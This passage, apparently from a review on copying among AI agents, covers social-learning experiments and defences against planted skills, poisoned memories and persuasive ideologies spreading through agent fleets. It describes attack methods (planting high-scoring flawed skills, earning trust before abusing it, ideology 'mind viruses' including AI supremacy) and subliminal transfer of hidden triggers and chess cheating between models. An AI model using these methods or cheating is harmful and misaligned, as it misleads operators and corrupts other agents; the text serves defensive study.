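With the numbers above, a population of only such learners would have an average fitness of 1.87, and 91% of them would behave correctly. Each failed copy leads to a new search, so copying no longer crowds out searching.

The calculation assumes that a learner can always tell, without using any resources, when a copied behaviour is wrong. A planted behaviour might instead look satisfactory until the environment next changes. In that case, if 1% of visible demonstrators show it, about 8% of the honest learners will be using it at any given time, because they copy it from one another. If 10% show it, 47% of the honest learners will be using it.

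Choosing better agents to copy may not be enough. In *An Evolutionary Model of Recombination in Social Learning*, Whitaker, Quillien and Zhao simulated 200 agents that tried to reconstruct a hidden string of nine digits. Individual learners discovered digits and joined them together, while social learners copied pieces from successful agents. When the individual learners checked each combination against the hidden string, populations recovered nearly all of it. When they didn't, populations stalled at about 80%, because nearly correct strings spread and nothing corrected them. Some social learners also combined copied pieces with their own, which sped up progress but didn't change the level populations eventually reached.

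*A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* describes another limit. When learners prefer demonstrators similar to themselves, the accuracy of what they can copy rises only to a ceiling. Copying can keep spreading after accuracy reaches that ceiling, and Rogers' paradox can return.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adds to the model an AI system that learns from everybody, and *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulates a population that can learn from several AI systems. Having several to copy did not help by itself, since the population did almost exactly as well as one made up of individual learners. It did much better with orchestration, meaning central coordination of the agents.

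### Ten agents and 25 options

Rogers' paradox also appears in bandit tasks, in which agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* confirms this for simulated learners. Jha and colleagues used a bandit task to test whether language models gain from watching one another.

Ten agents running the same model chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option's payoff varied randomly around a fixed average, so information did not go out of date as it does in Rogers' model. Before choosing, an agent could look up one peer's latest choice and payoff. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for both looking and choosing, and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

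Copying could raise the payoff of a simple algorithm in this task. The solo version picked the option with the highest estimated payoff plus a bonus for options it had rarely tried. The social version used the same kind of rule to decide whether to consult a peer, and which one. Over the 100 rounds, the social version's payoff per agent was 25.68 higher than the solo version's, mainly because it found good options sooner.

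The language models showed no such gain. The table compares agents that could observe peers with agents that could not, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Model | Reward per round at equal token use | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −52% |

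Only GPT-OSS-20B's drop in reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With eight runs per model, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The algorithm's gain works out at about 0.26 per round, smaller than the standard errors for Qwen and Ministral. The results are therefore better evidence that GPT-OSS-20B used its peers badly than that the other two models gained nothing.

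In 93.2% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied had a higher average payoff than the best one it had found for itself. This figure probably overstates the benefit of copying, since an agent that stops searching early has only a poor option of its own to compare. Once agents could see good options, they crowded onto them and left much of the bandit unexplored. Copying helped each copier at that moment, but it reduced the searching that might have found the population something better.

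Qwen agents that could observe their peers also made a choice in fewer rounds (81.0%, compared with 98.1% for solo agents), because some used their whole token allowance deciding whether and whom to observe.

Jha and colleagues tried a fix for each problem in both solo and social populations. The first fix reserved half of each agent's tokens for making a choice, which raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by almost 20 percentage points. In a random 15% of rounds, the second fix barred agents from observing and made them choose an option they had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS-20B's social populations then used a wider range of options.

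Neither repair made social agents reliably better than solo agents with the same repair. Forced search raised Ministral's reward per round by 1.03 for solo agents but only 0.33 for social ones. The social agents also failed to make a choice more often than they had without forced search. Jha and colleagues conclude that the models are also poor at weighing what they learn from peers against what they find alone.

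GPT-OSS-20B did seem to benefit in another version of the task, with practically unlimited options. Its social agents earned 0.82 more per round than solo agents, with a standard error of 0.47. The advantage nearly disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, and social agents earned slightly less than solo agents when payoffs changed every ten. This fits Rogers' argument that copied information loses value in a changing environment.

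### Agents that rewrite their skills

Agents can improve skill files, but not the options in a bandit. In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents write, revise and copy skill files for a benchmark in which every answer must satisfy several instructions. Each condition had six populations of five agents running either GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash. The agents learned for 49 rounds on 100 training examples, and the experimenters tested their skills on 200 others. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one again or leave its skills alone. Social agents could instead copy the skill a peer had just used, along with its training score.

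At equal token use, social populations scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo ones with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. The standard errors were 0.35 and 0.85, so neither difference was clearly more than noise. Copying did change how quickly GLM's agents improved. Social agents were on average 1.3 points ahead over the whole run, but solo agents had nearly caught up by the end.

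With GPT-OSS-120B, copying instead reduced token use. Social populations used 17.3 million fewer learning tokens than solo populations, about a third less. Part of this saving came from the experiment's design, which required every new revision, but not copied skills, to be tested on all 100 training examples. But an operator might make the same saving by trusting a peer's reported score. The operator would then have a reason to keep agents copying even if it didn't make them more accurate, and a false score would be especially useful to an attacker.

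The timing of copying may also matter. When Jha and colleagues made each GLM agent copy exactly four times, agents that spread their copying over the run finished 2.4 points above those that copied only in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points above solo agents. Peers had usually improved their skills by the later rounds, so there was more worth copying. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

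Simple rules also did well when they replaced the models' own decisions about copying. One rule decided at random whether an agent should revise its own skill or copy a peer, and which peer to copy. It used less than a quarter of the learning tokens used by a program that only searched alone, and came within about one percentage point of that program's final accuracy. When both used the same number of tokens, the random rule beat the program by 1.6 points with GLM. A more complex rule that favoured peers with good scores had no clear advantage over choosing at random, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' scores almost identical.

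Copying may benefit people more than it benefits AI agents. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 19 week-long contests in which entrants could see and reuse one another's code. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader, and the best final score was on average 40 times better than the first. Entries that built on the leader also carried forward ideas from many people. The contests had no comparison group that worked without shared code throughout, so they don't show how much of this progress came from copying. Jha and colleagues had such a group, and their social agents did only slightly better than it did.

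### Fewer independent discoveries

Jha and colleagues traced each final skill back to the first revision of the file that all the agents started with. They counted skills that descend from the same first revision as one lineage. With GPT-OSS-120B, solo populations ended with an average of 4.83 lineages among their five agents, while social populations ended with one. With GLM-5.3-Flash, solo populations ended with five and social ones with an average of 2.33. Skills within a lineage could still differ, because agents often revised what they had copied.

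Repeated copying reduces the number of lineages even if no skill is better than another. Suppose that at each step a random agent replaces its skill with a random peer's. On average, a group of N agents needs (N − 1)² such copies before every skill descends from one ancestor, which is 16 copies for five agents. GPT-OSS-120B agents observed a peer about 88 times per population, although they did not always use the skill they saw. A fleet of 100 agents would need 9,801 copies, or about 98 per agent, so a large fleet would probably lose its lineages more slowly than groups of five do. But if every agent copied the top scorer, a fleet of any size would be left with one lineage after a single round.

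*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used larger populations and separated selection from chance. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with different system prompts (the standing instructions an agent reads before each task) solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and each received an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. One market fined wrong answers, and another charged for tokens. In a neutral version, the experimenters replaced two random agents per round and copied the prompts of random survivors.

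| Condition | Founding lineages left | Largest lineage's share of agents | Accuracy, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 5.1 | 47% | 37% to 94% |
| Charge for tokens | 1.3 | 93% | 37% to 10% |
| Neutral | 6.7 | 32% | 38% to 67% |

The market that charged for tokens replaced about as many agents per round as the neutral version, so its much greater loss of lineages came from selection. In eight of its ten runs, every final prompt descended from a single founder. Many of these prompts told agents to answer without showing any work, which saved tokens but ruined accuracy. The market did not penalise wrong answers, so the loss of accuracy did not stop these prompts from spreading. However, the experimenters imposed the copying rule, so the agents did not choose whom to copy.

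Neither experiment included a strategic agent, so any implications for exploitation are inferred. If a fleet shares one ancestor, a flaw or planted change in that ancestor could reach nearly every agent unless later revisions removed it. With five separate lineages, the same change would reach only one agent in five.

A flaw placed at random does not reach more agents on average when all their skills descend from one ancestor. If one of five founding skills is flawed and each is equally likely to take over, the flaw has a one in five chance of reaching every agent and otherwise disappears. The expected share of affected agents is 20%, the same as without copying. But a strategic agent can raise that share by making its flawed skill score well in training, or by waiting to see which lineage is spreading most and tampering with it.

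Shared ancestry also weakens any safeguard that relies on agents checking one another. Suppose each founding skill has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes its users give the same wrong answer to some question, and five agents settle the question by majority vote. The vote goes wrong 0.9% of the time if their skills have five separate ancestors, but 10% of the time if all five share one. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes the same problem among people, whose combined opinions become less useful as they adopt one another's views, because those opinions are less independent.

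An attacker may also be able to exploit how agents choose their peers. In the skill-file experiment, both models gave much of their attention to the peers at the top of the list, although the first peer's training scores were no better than the others'. Jha and colleagues always listed peers in the same order, so they cannot tell whether the models responded to position or to something about those particular peers. If position was the reason, an attacker could attract copiers just by getting its agent listed first.

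## Whether copying can be protected without losing its benefit

An operator can protect a fleet against planted material in several ways, but each reduces the benefit of copying. In the two-agent model of Barfuss and colleagues, learning from another agent's choices raised rewards by at most 14%. When the benefit is that small, even a protection with little overhead can cancel it.

### What a check costs

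The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent pays 10 to find a procedure by searching and 1 to copy one. For another 2, it can check what it copied. A planted procedure costs its user 100. The check catches 80% of planted procedures and never rejects a good one, and an agent that catches a planted one goes back to searching. If a share f of the visible procedures is planted, unchecked copying has an expected cost of

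1 + 100f,

and checked copying has an expected cost of

1 + 2 + f(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = 3 + 28f.

| Share planted (f) | Unchecked copying | Checked copying | Searching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 2 | 3.28 | 10 |
| 5% | 6 | 4.40 | 10 |
| 10% | 11 | 5.80 | 10 |
| 25% | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 41 | 14.20 | 10 |

Checked copying beats unchecked copying when f is above 2.8%. Searching alone beats unchecked copying when f is above 9%, but it beats checked copying only when f is above 25%.

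These thresholds depend heavily on the quality of the check. If the check also rejects 10% of good procedures, it is worth using only when f is above 4.1%. If it catches fewer than about a quarter of planted procedures, it is never worth using, because unchecked copying is better when f is below 9% and searching is better when f is higher.

### When the attacker responds

The share of planted procedures will probably change, because attackers gain more from planting when more agents copy without checking. Suppose 100 copiers see each planted procedure, and the attacker gains 1 unit for each copier fooled and uses 50 units to plant each procedure. If nobody checks, each procedure fools all 100 copiers and the attacker has a net gain of 50, so it plants more. If everyone checks, each procedure fools only 20 copiers and the attacker has a net loss of 30.

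If copiers decide for themselves whether to check, they and the attackers reach an equilibrium when 37.5% of copiers don't check. A planted procedure then fools 50 copiers, just enough to cover the attacker's cost. At equilibrium, 2.8% of procedures are planted, the share at which copiers do equally well with or without the check, and the average cost per copier is 3.78. Raising the attacker's cost to 80 doesn't lower the share planted, but it increases the share of copiers who skip the check to 75%. Halving the cost of the check helps more, reducing the share planted to 1.4% and the average cost per copier to 2.39.

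An operator who sets the rules for the whole fleet can do better by having agents check a random 63% of what they copy. Planting then loses money, so an attacker who responds to incentives stops, and copiers pay only 2.26 on average.

But if planting an item costs the attacker less than 20, the attacker profits even when every copier checks. The share of planted items then rises until copying is no better than searching. This case may be more realistic, since publishing a skill file costs almost nothing. Checks would then have to be combined with protections that make planting more costly or reduce the number of copiers each planted item reaches.

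### Trying a behaviour before adopting it

Checked copying is a form of critical social learning, a strategy described by Enquist and colleagues in which individuals copy first and then try learning on their own if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. They found that the strategy's stability hardly depends on how often individual learning succeeds, so a fleet of agents that rarely find solutions on their own could still use it.

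*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) compares critical learners, which copy first, with conditional social learners, which search first and copy only if the search fails. A conditional learner searches every time, so it gives up most of what copying saves, but it sees less planted material. If half its searches succeed, it copies half as often as a critical learner.

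In simulations of 6,400 individuals on a grid, both strategies could raise average fitness above that of a population that only searched, although random copying outcompeted both under some conditions. Random copying could also spread even while it pushed average fitness below that of lone searchers.

The model assumes that a learner can tell when a behaviour doesn't suit its environment, even if it doesn't know what would. An attacker will try to plant behaviours that pass this test. The auditing agent used by Ahn and Chang gives a rough idea of how many get through. When teams used basic memory, the agent flagged about 52% of otherwise successful attacks on reasoning questions, 42% on questions about common misconceptions and only 15% on medical questions. In the example above, a check that caught 15% of planted procedures would never be worth using.

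The auditor did better when combined with G-Memory, the more selective memory system. Attacks then succeeded undetected on 7% of reasoning questions, 18% of misconception questions and 28% of medical questions, far below the rates with neither protection. However, the auditor read the records only after the debates, so in ordinary use someone might already have acted on a wrong answer.

### Agents that search alone

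An operator can also have some agents search for themselves instead of copying. Universal copying lets information go stale, as in Rogers' model. It also amplifies individual errors, according to *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*. Agents that search for themselves bring in new information and give the operator independent results to compare with what the copiers are using.

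In the example above, having ten of 100 agents search alone adds about 0.70 to the average cost per agent, compared with having everyone make checked copies. Suppose each searcher also compares its result with one visible procedure. If 2.8% of procedures are planted, at least one of the ten searchers will see a planted procedure in about a quarter of rounds. If the searchers recognise what they find, they can alert the operator to an attack within a few rounds, but the copiers remain exposed until then.

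The evidence that AI agents benefit from forced independent search is weak. In the bandit experiments of Jha and colleagues, it did not make social agents reliably better than solo ones, although those experiments had no attacker. Telling agents not to copy may also not isolate them enough, because an agent that searches the web by itself can still land on a page another agent has written.

*Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* suggests a way to keep opinions diverse without assigning anyone to search. In its model, individuals benefit from being well informed and from having others listen to them. If listeners prefer original opinions, some individuals gain by holding views that differ from the majority's. However, a strategic agent can easily invent an opinion that is original but false.

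### Trust based on past results

Another protection gives more weight to agents that have contributed to good answers before. In the system of Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, each agent starts with the same credibility score C, such as 0.5. After every question, the system replaces C with

C × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

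The reward runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η sets how quickly scores change. A coordinator, another language model, then uses the scores to combine the agents' answers.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents deliberately introduced subtle errors, so a simple majority vote could easily favour the attackers. Coordinators that saw the scores were more accurate than those that didn't in almost every combination of model, task and communication network. With Qwen2.5 7B agents and school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5%. In one case, when Mistral 7B agents answered open-ended research questions, accuracy fell by 7 points.

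This protection works only if there is a judge for the answers, which in these experiments was a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. Measuring contributions exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the system must work out what every possible subset of the team would have answered. A team of five agents has 32 subsets, but a team of 30 has more than a billion. When agents talk to one another, the system uses a language model to estimate their contributions instead.

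An attacker can also earn trust before abusing it. Suppose a newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, and each good answer multiplies an agent's score by 1.1 and each bad one by 0.9. After helping with five good answers, an attacker has a score of 0.81. It can then spoil four answers and still have 0.53, more than it started with. The attacker in Ahn and Chang's experiments also contributed to correct answers first, so this system would probably have raised its score. And if an attacker's score falls below 0.5, it can return under a new name unless the operator controls who joins.

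### Signals that are costly to fake

A signal of trustworthiness is reliable if an attacker would lose more by faking it than they would gain. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who had earlier helped develop the theory of prestige bias, applied a related idea to cultural learning. He argued that learners look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be a sacrifice for someone who didn't hold the belief they express. For example, a person who says a mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one. The display can require little sacrifice from an honest demonstrator, as long as it would require a large one from someone dishonest.

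Demonstrators in the social learning strategies tournament gave displays of this kind unintentionally whenever they performed a behaviour. A skill registry could create a similar condition by requiring authors to use the skills they submit in their own work, or to pay a deposit that they lose if a skill proves harmful.

Suppose the deposit is 30, and 2% of honest authors lose it by mistake while 80% of attackers do. The expected cost is 0.60 for an honest author and 24 for an attacker. In the earlier example, a planted procedure brings in only 20 if every copier checks, so the deposit would deter the attacker even if planting were otherwise free. But it would also exclude honest authors who can't afford it, and the registry would need a fair way to decide which skills are harmful.

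By contrast, an agent could easily fake the one-line claims of rank that Mammen and colleagues tested. A wrong suggestion from a supposed physician even made a small version of DeepSeek-R1 more confident in its wrong answers.

Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the influence of rank inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a school pupil. Subtracting the difference between the two made the model more accurate when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. But if the method makes a model less responsive to all experts, the model will also learn less from honest ones.

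### Labels and warnings

Recording where an item came from lets an agent treat outside material with more caution. Han tested source labels in 1,200 runs in which an outside agent sent a target agent a harmful request. A strong label, which marked such messages as untrusted, lowered the target's compliance rate by 56 to 61 percentage points. A weak label had a quarter to half of that effect.

These labels are text, so an attacker can write text that contradicts them. When the request falsely appeared to come from the agent's own user, the strong label helped less, though it still reduced compliance overall. Han didn't test a cryptographic signature, which would be much harder to forge. But a signature would show only who sent an item, and a known sender can still be wrong or dishonest. Strong labels also worsened performance on harmless tasks, by an amount that varied with the model and the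 program running it.

Agents are especially likely to lose track of where a claim came from when they store what they read. In Ahn and Chang's experiments, agents running Gemma 4 31B gave the attacker's wrong answer a probability of 0.61 when the false claim was in a record of a past success, before the attacker had spoken in the new debate. They gave it 0.03 after hearing the attacker make the same claim directly. Ahn and Chang therefore recommend validating individual contributions before agents reuse a record.

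A general warning can work very well against ideas that spread through persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, one of which had instructions to spread an ideology such as whale welfare or AI supremacy over people. The researchers used a language model to alter these instructions over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

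Adding a brief warning about such ideas to the other agents' system prompts made them almost completely immune. This worked much better than Han's warnings did against an agent's own stored record of success. One plausible reason is that the agents here met the idea in messages from others, before it had entered a memory they trusted. Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that more infectious ideas may evolve in larger and more capable groups of agents. A warning could also make agents less open to useful ideas, much as GPT-5 resisted almost all persuasion when told to ignore status.

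### Limiting what one source can fill

An operator can limit how much of what an agent sees comes from any one source. Suppose 50 agents each have one line in a feed, and an attacker fills another 50 lines. A limit of one line per account cuts the attacker's share from 50% to 2%, well below the 11% tipping point of a fully conformist population. But if the attacker opens 50 accounts, its share returns to 50%. The limit therefore protects copiers only if accounts are costly or hard to obtain.

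A similar limit could apply when an agent searches a shared memory. In Srivastava and He's test, 12 requests returned 48 results, 23 of which were planted records. If those records all came from one source, a limit of one record per source for each request would have let in at most 12. This would have cut the planted share from 48% to 25% or less, provided that other records filled the empty places.

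Counting independent sources would be better than counting accounts. Kendal and colleagues mention evidence that people's conformity depends on whether demonstrators got their information independently or from one another. If a registry recorded where each item came from, it could treat 50 accounts that repeat one text as a single source. But any such limit also restricts honest agents with a lot to contribute, such as those furthest ahead on the German wikis.

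The evidence for these limits comes mainly from such calculations, but the mind virus experiments tested a related protection. In some runs, the infected agent could send messages to only one other agent, which could then contact the rest. Ideas spread much less in this network, mostly because they failed to get past the intermediary. However, the researchers had developed these ideas in a network where every agent could reach every other, so ideas designed for the restricted network might spread better there. An intermediary can also slow the spread of useful discoveries.

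### Mixing different models

A fleet that runs several models is harder to exploit with an attack that works on only some of them. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideologies spread more widely, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents readily adopted whale welfare. Mixing models may therefore give little protection against planted material that looks harmless.

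Agents that resist an idea can protect others by not passing it on. Suppose that in a fleet of susceptible agents, each agent that adopts an idea persuades 1.5 others on average. If half the fleet resists, each adopter persuades only 0.75 others, and the idea dies out. This calculation assumes agents contact one another at random. The experiments compared groups that each ran a single model, so they don't show how well a mixed group would do.

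Mixing models can also make copying less useful, because a procedure that works for one model may not work for another. Agents could deal with this by copying mainly from others that run the same model. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (Smaldino and Pérez Velilla, 2025) simulated two intermixed groups that needed different behaviours. Each individual carried a marker that indicated its group with varying reliability. Copying from others with the same marker helped when individual learning was error-prone and the groups' needs differed enough, but only if the markers were reliable enough.

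An operator could make such a marker reliable by having the system attach the model's name instead of letting agents state it themselves. But if agents then copied only agents running the same model, the fleet would split into several smaller fleets, each as uniform as before. Running several models may also mean using some that are less capable or more expensive.

### Why reading the content may not be enough

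Checking copied text for harm works only if the harm is visible. A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that have no visible connection to the text, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers in the required format, and train a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

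The signal that transfers a trait seems to lie in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely a model was to produce each token with and without a trait. In sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference on average, and for a malicious trait the figure was 71%. Earlier work cited in the paper found that excluding tokens on which differently biased teachers disagree weakens the transfer. But to find those tokens, a defender has to compare models with and without the trait, which requires knowing or guessing which trait to look for.

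Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained models with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

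The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent it could not beat fairly. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

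In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. A developer who trains one of its models on another can use these probabilities, but they don't appear in a wiki page or a skill file. Plain text was still enough to pass on some skills. Training a student on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The French rule also spread through plain text in a variant with a different kind of teacher, though that experiment used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. All the students in these experiments were trained with LoRA, so the results don't show whether such traits survive when a developer trains all of a model's weights.

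A fleet is vulnerable when a model is trained on text from others that share its base model. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original experiments the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Recording which model wrote each training text, and using text from a different base model, may therefore help where reading the text doesn't. The drawback is that a developer may have to give up its most convenient source of training data, the output of its own agents.

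A developer can also test the student after training, but the test has to include the situation that triggers the trait. Any number of prompts with male names would have missed the French rule. If each prompt with a female name independently triggered the rule at the measured rate, ten of them would have had about a 93% chance of revealing it, but a tester would have needed a reason to try them.
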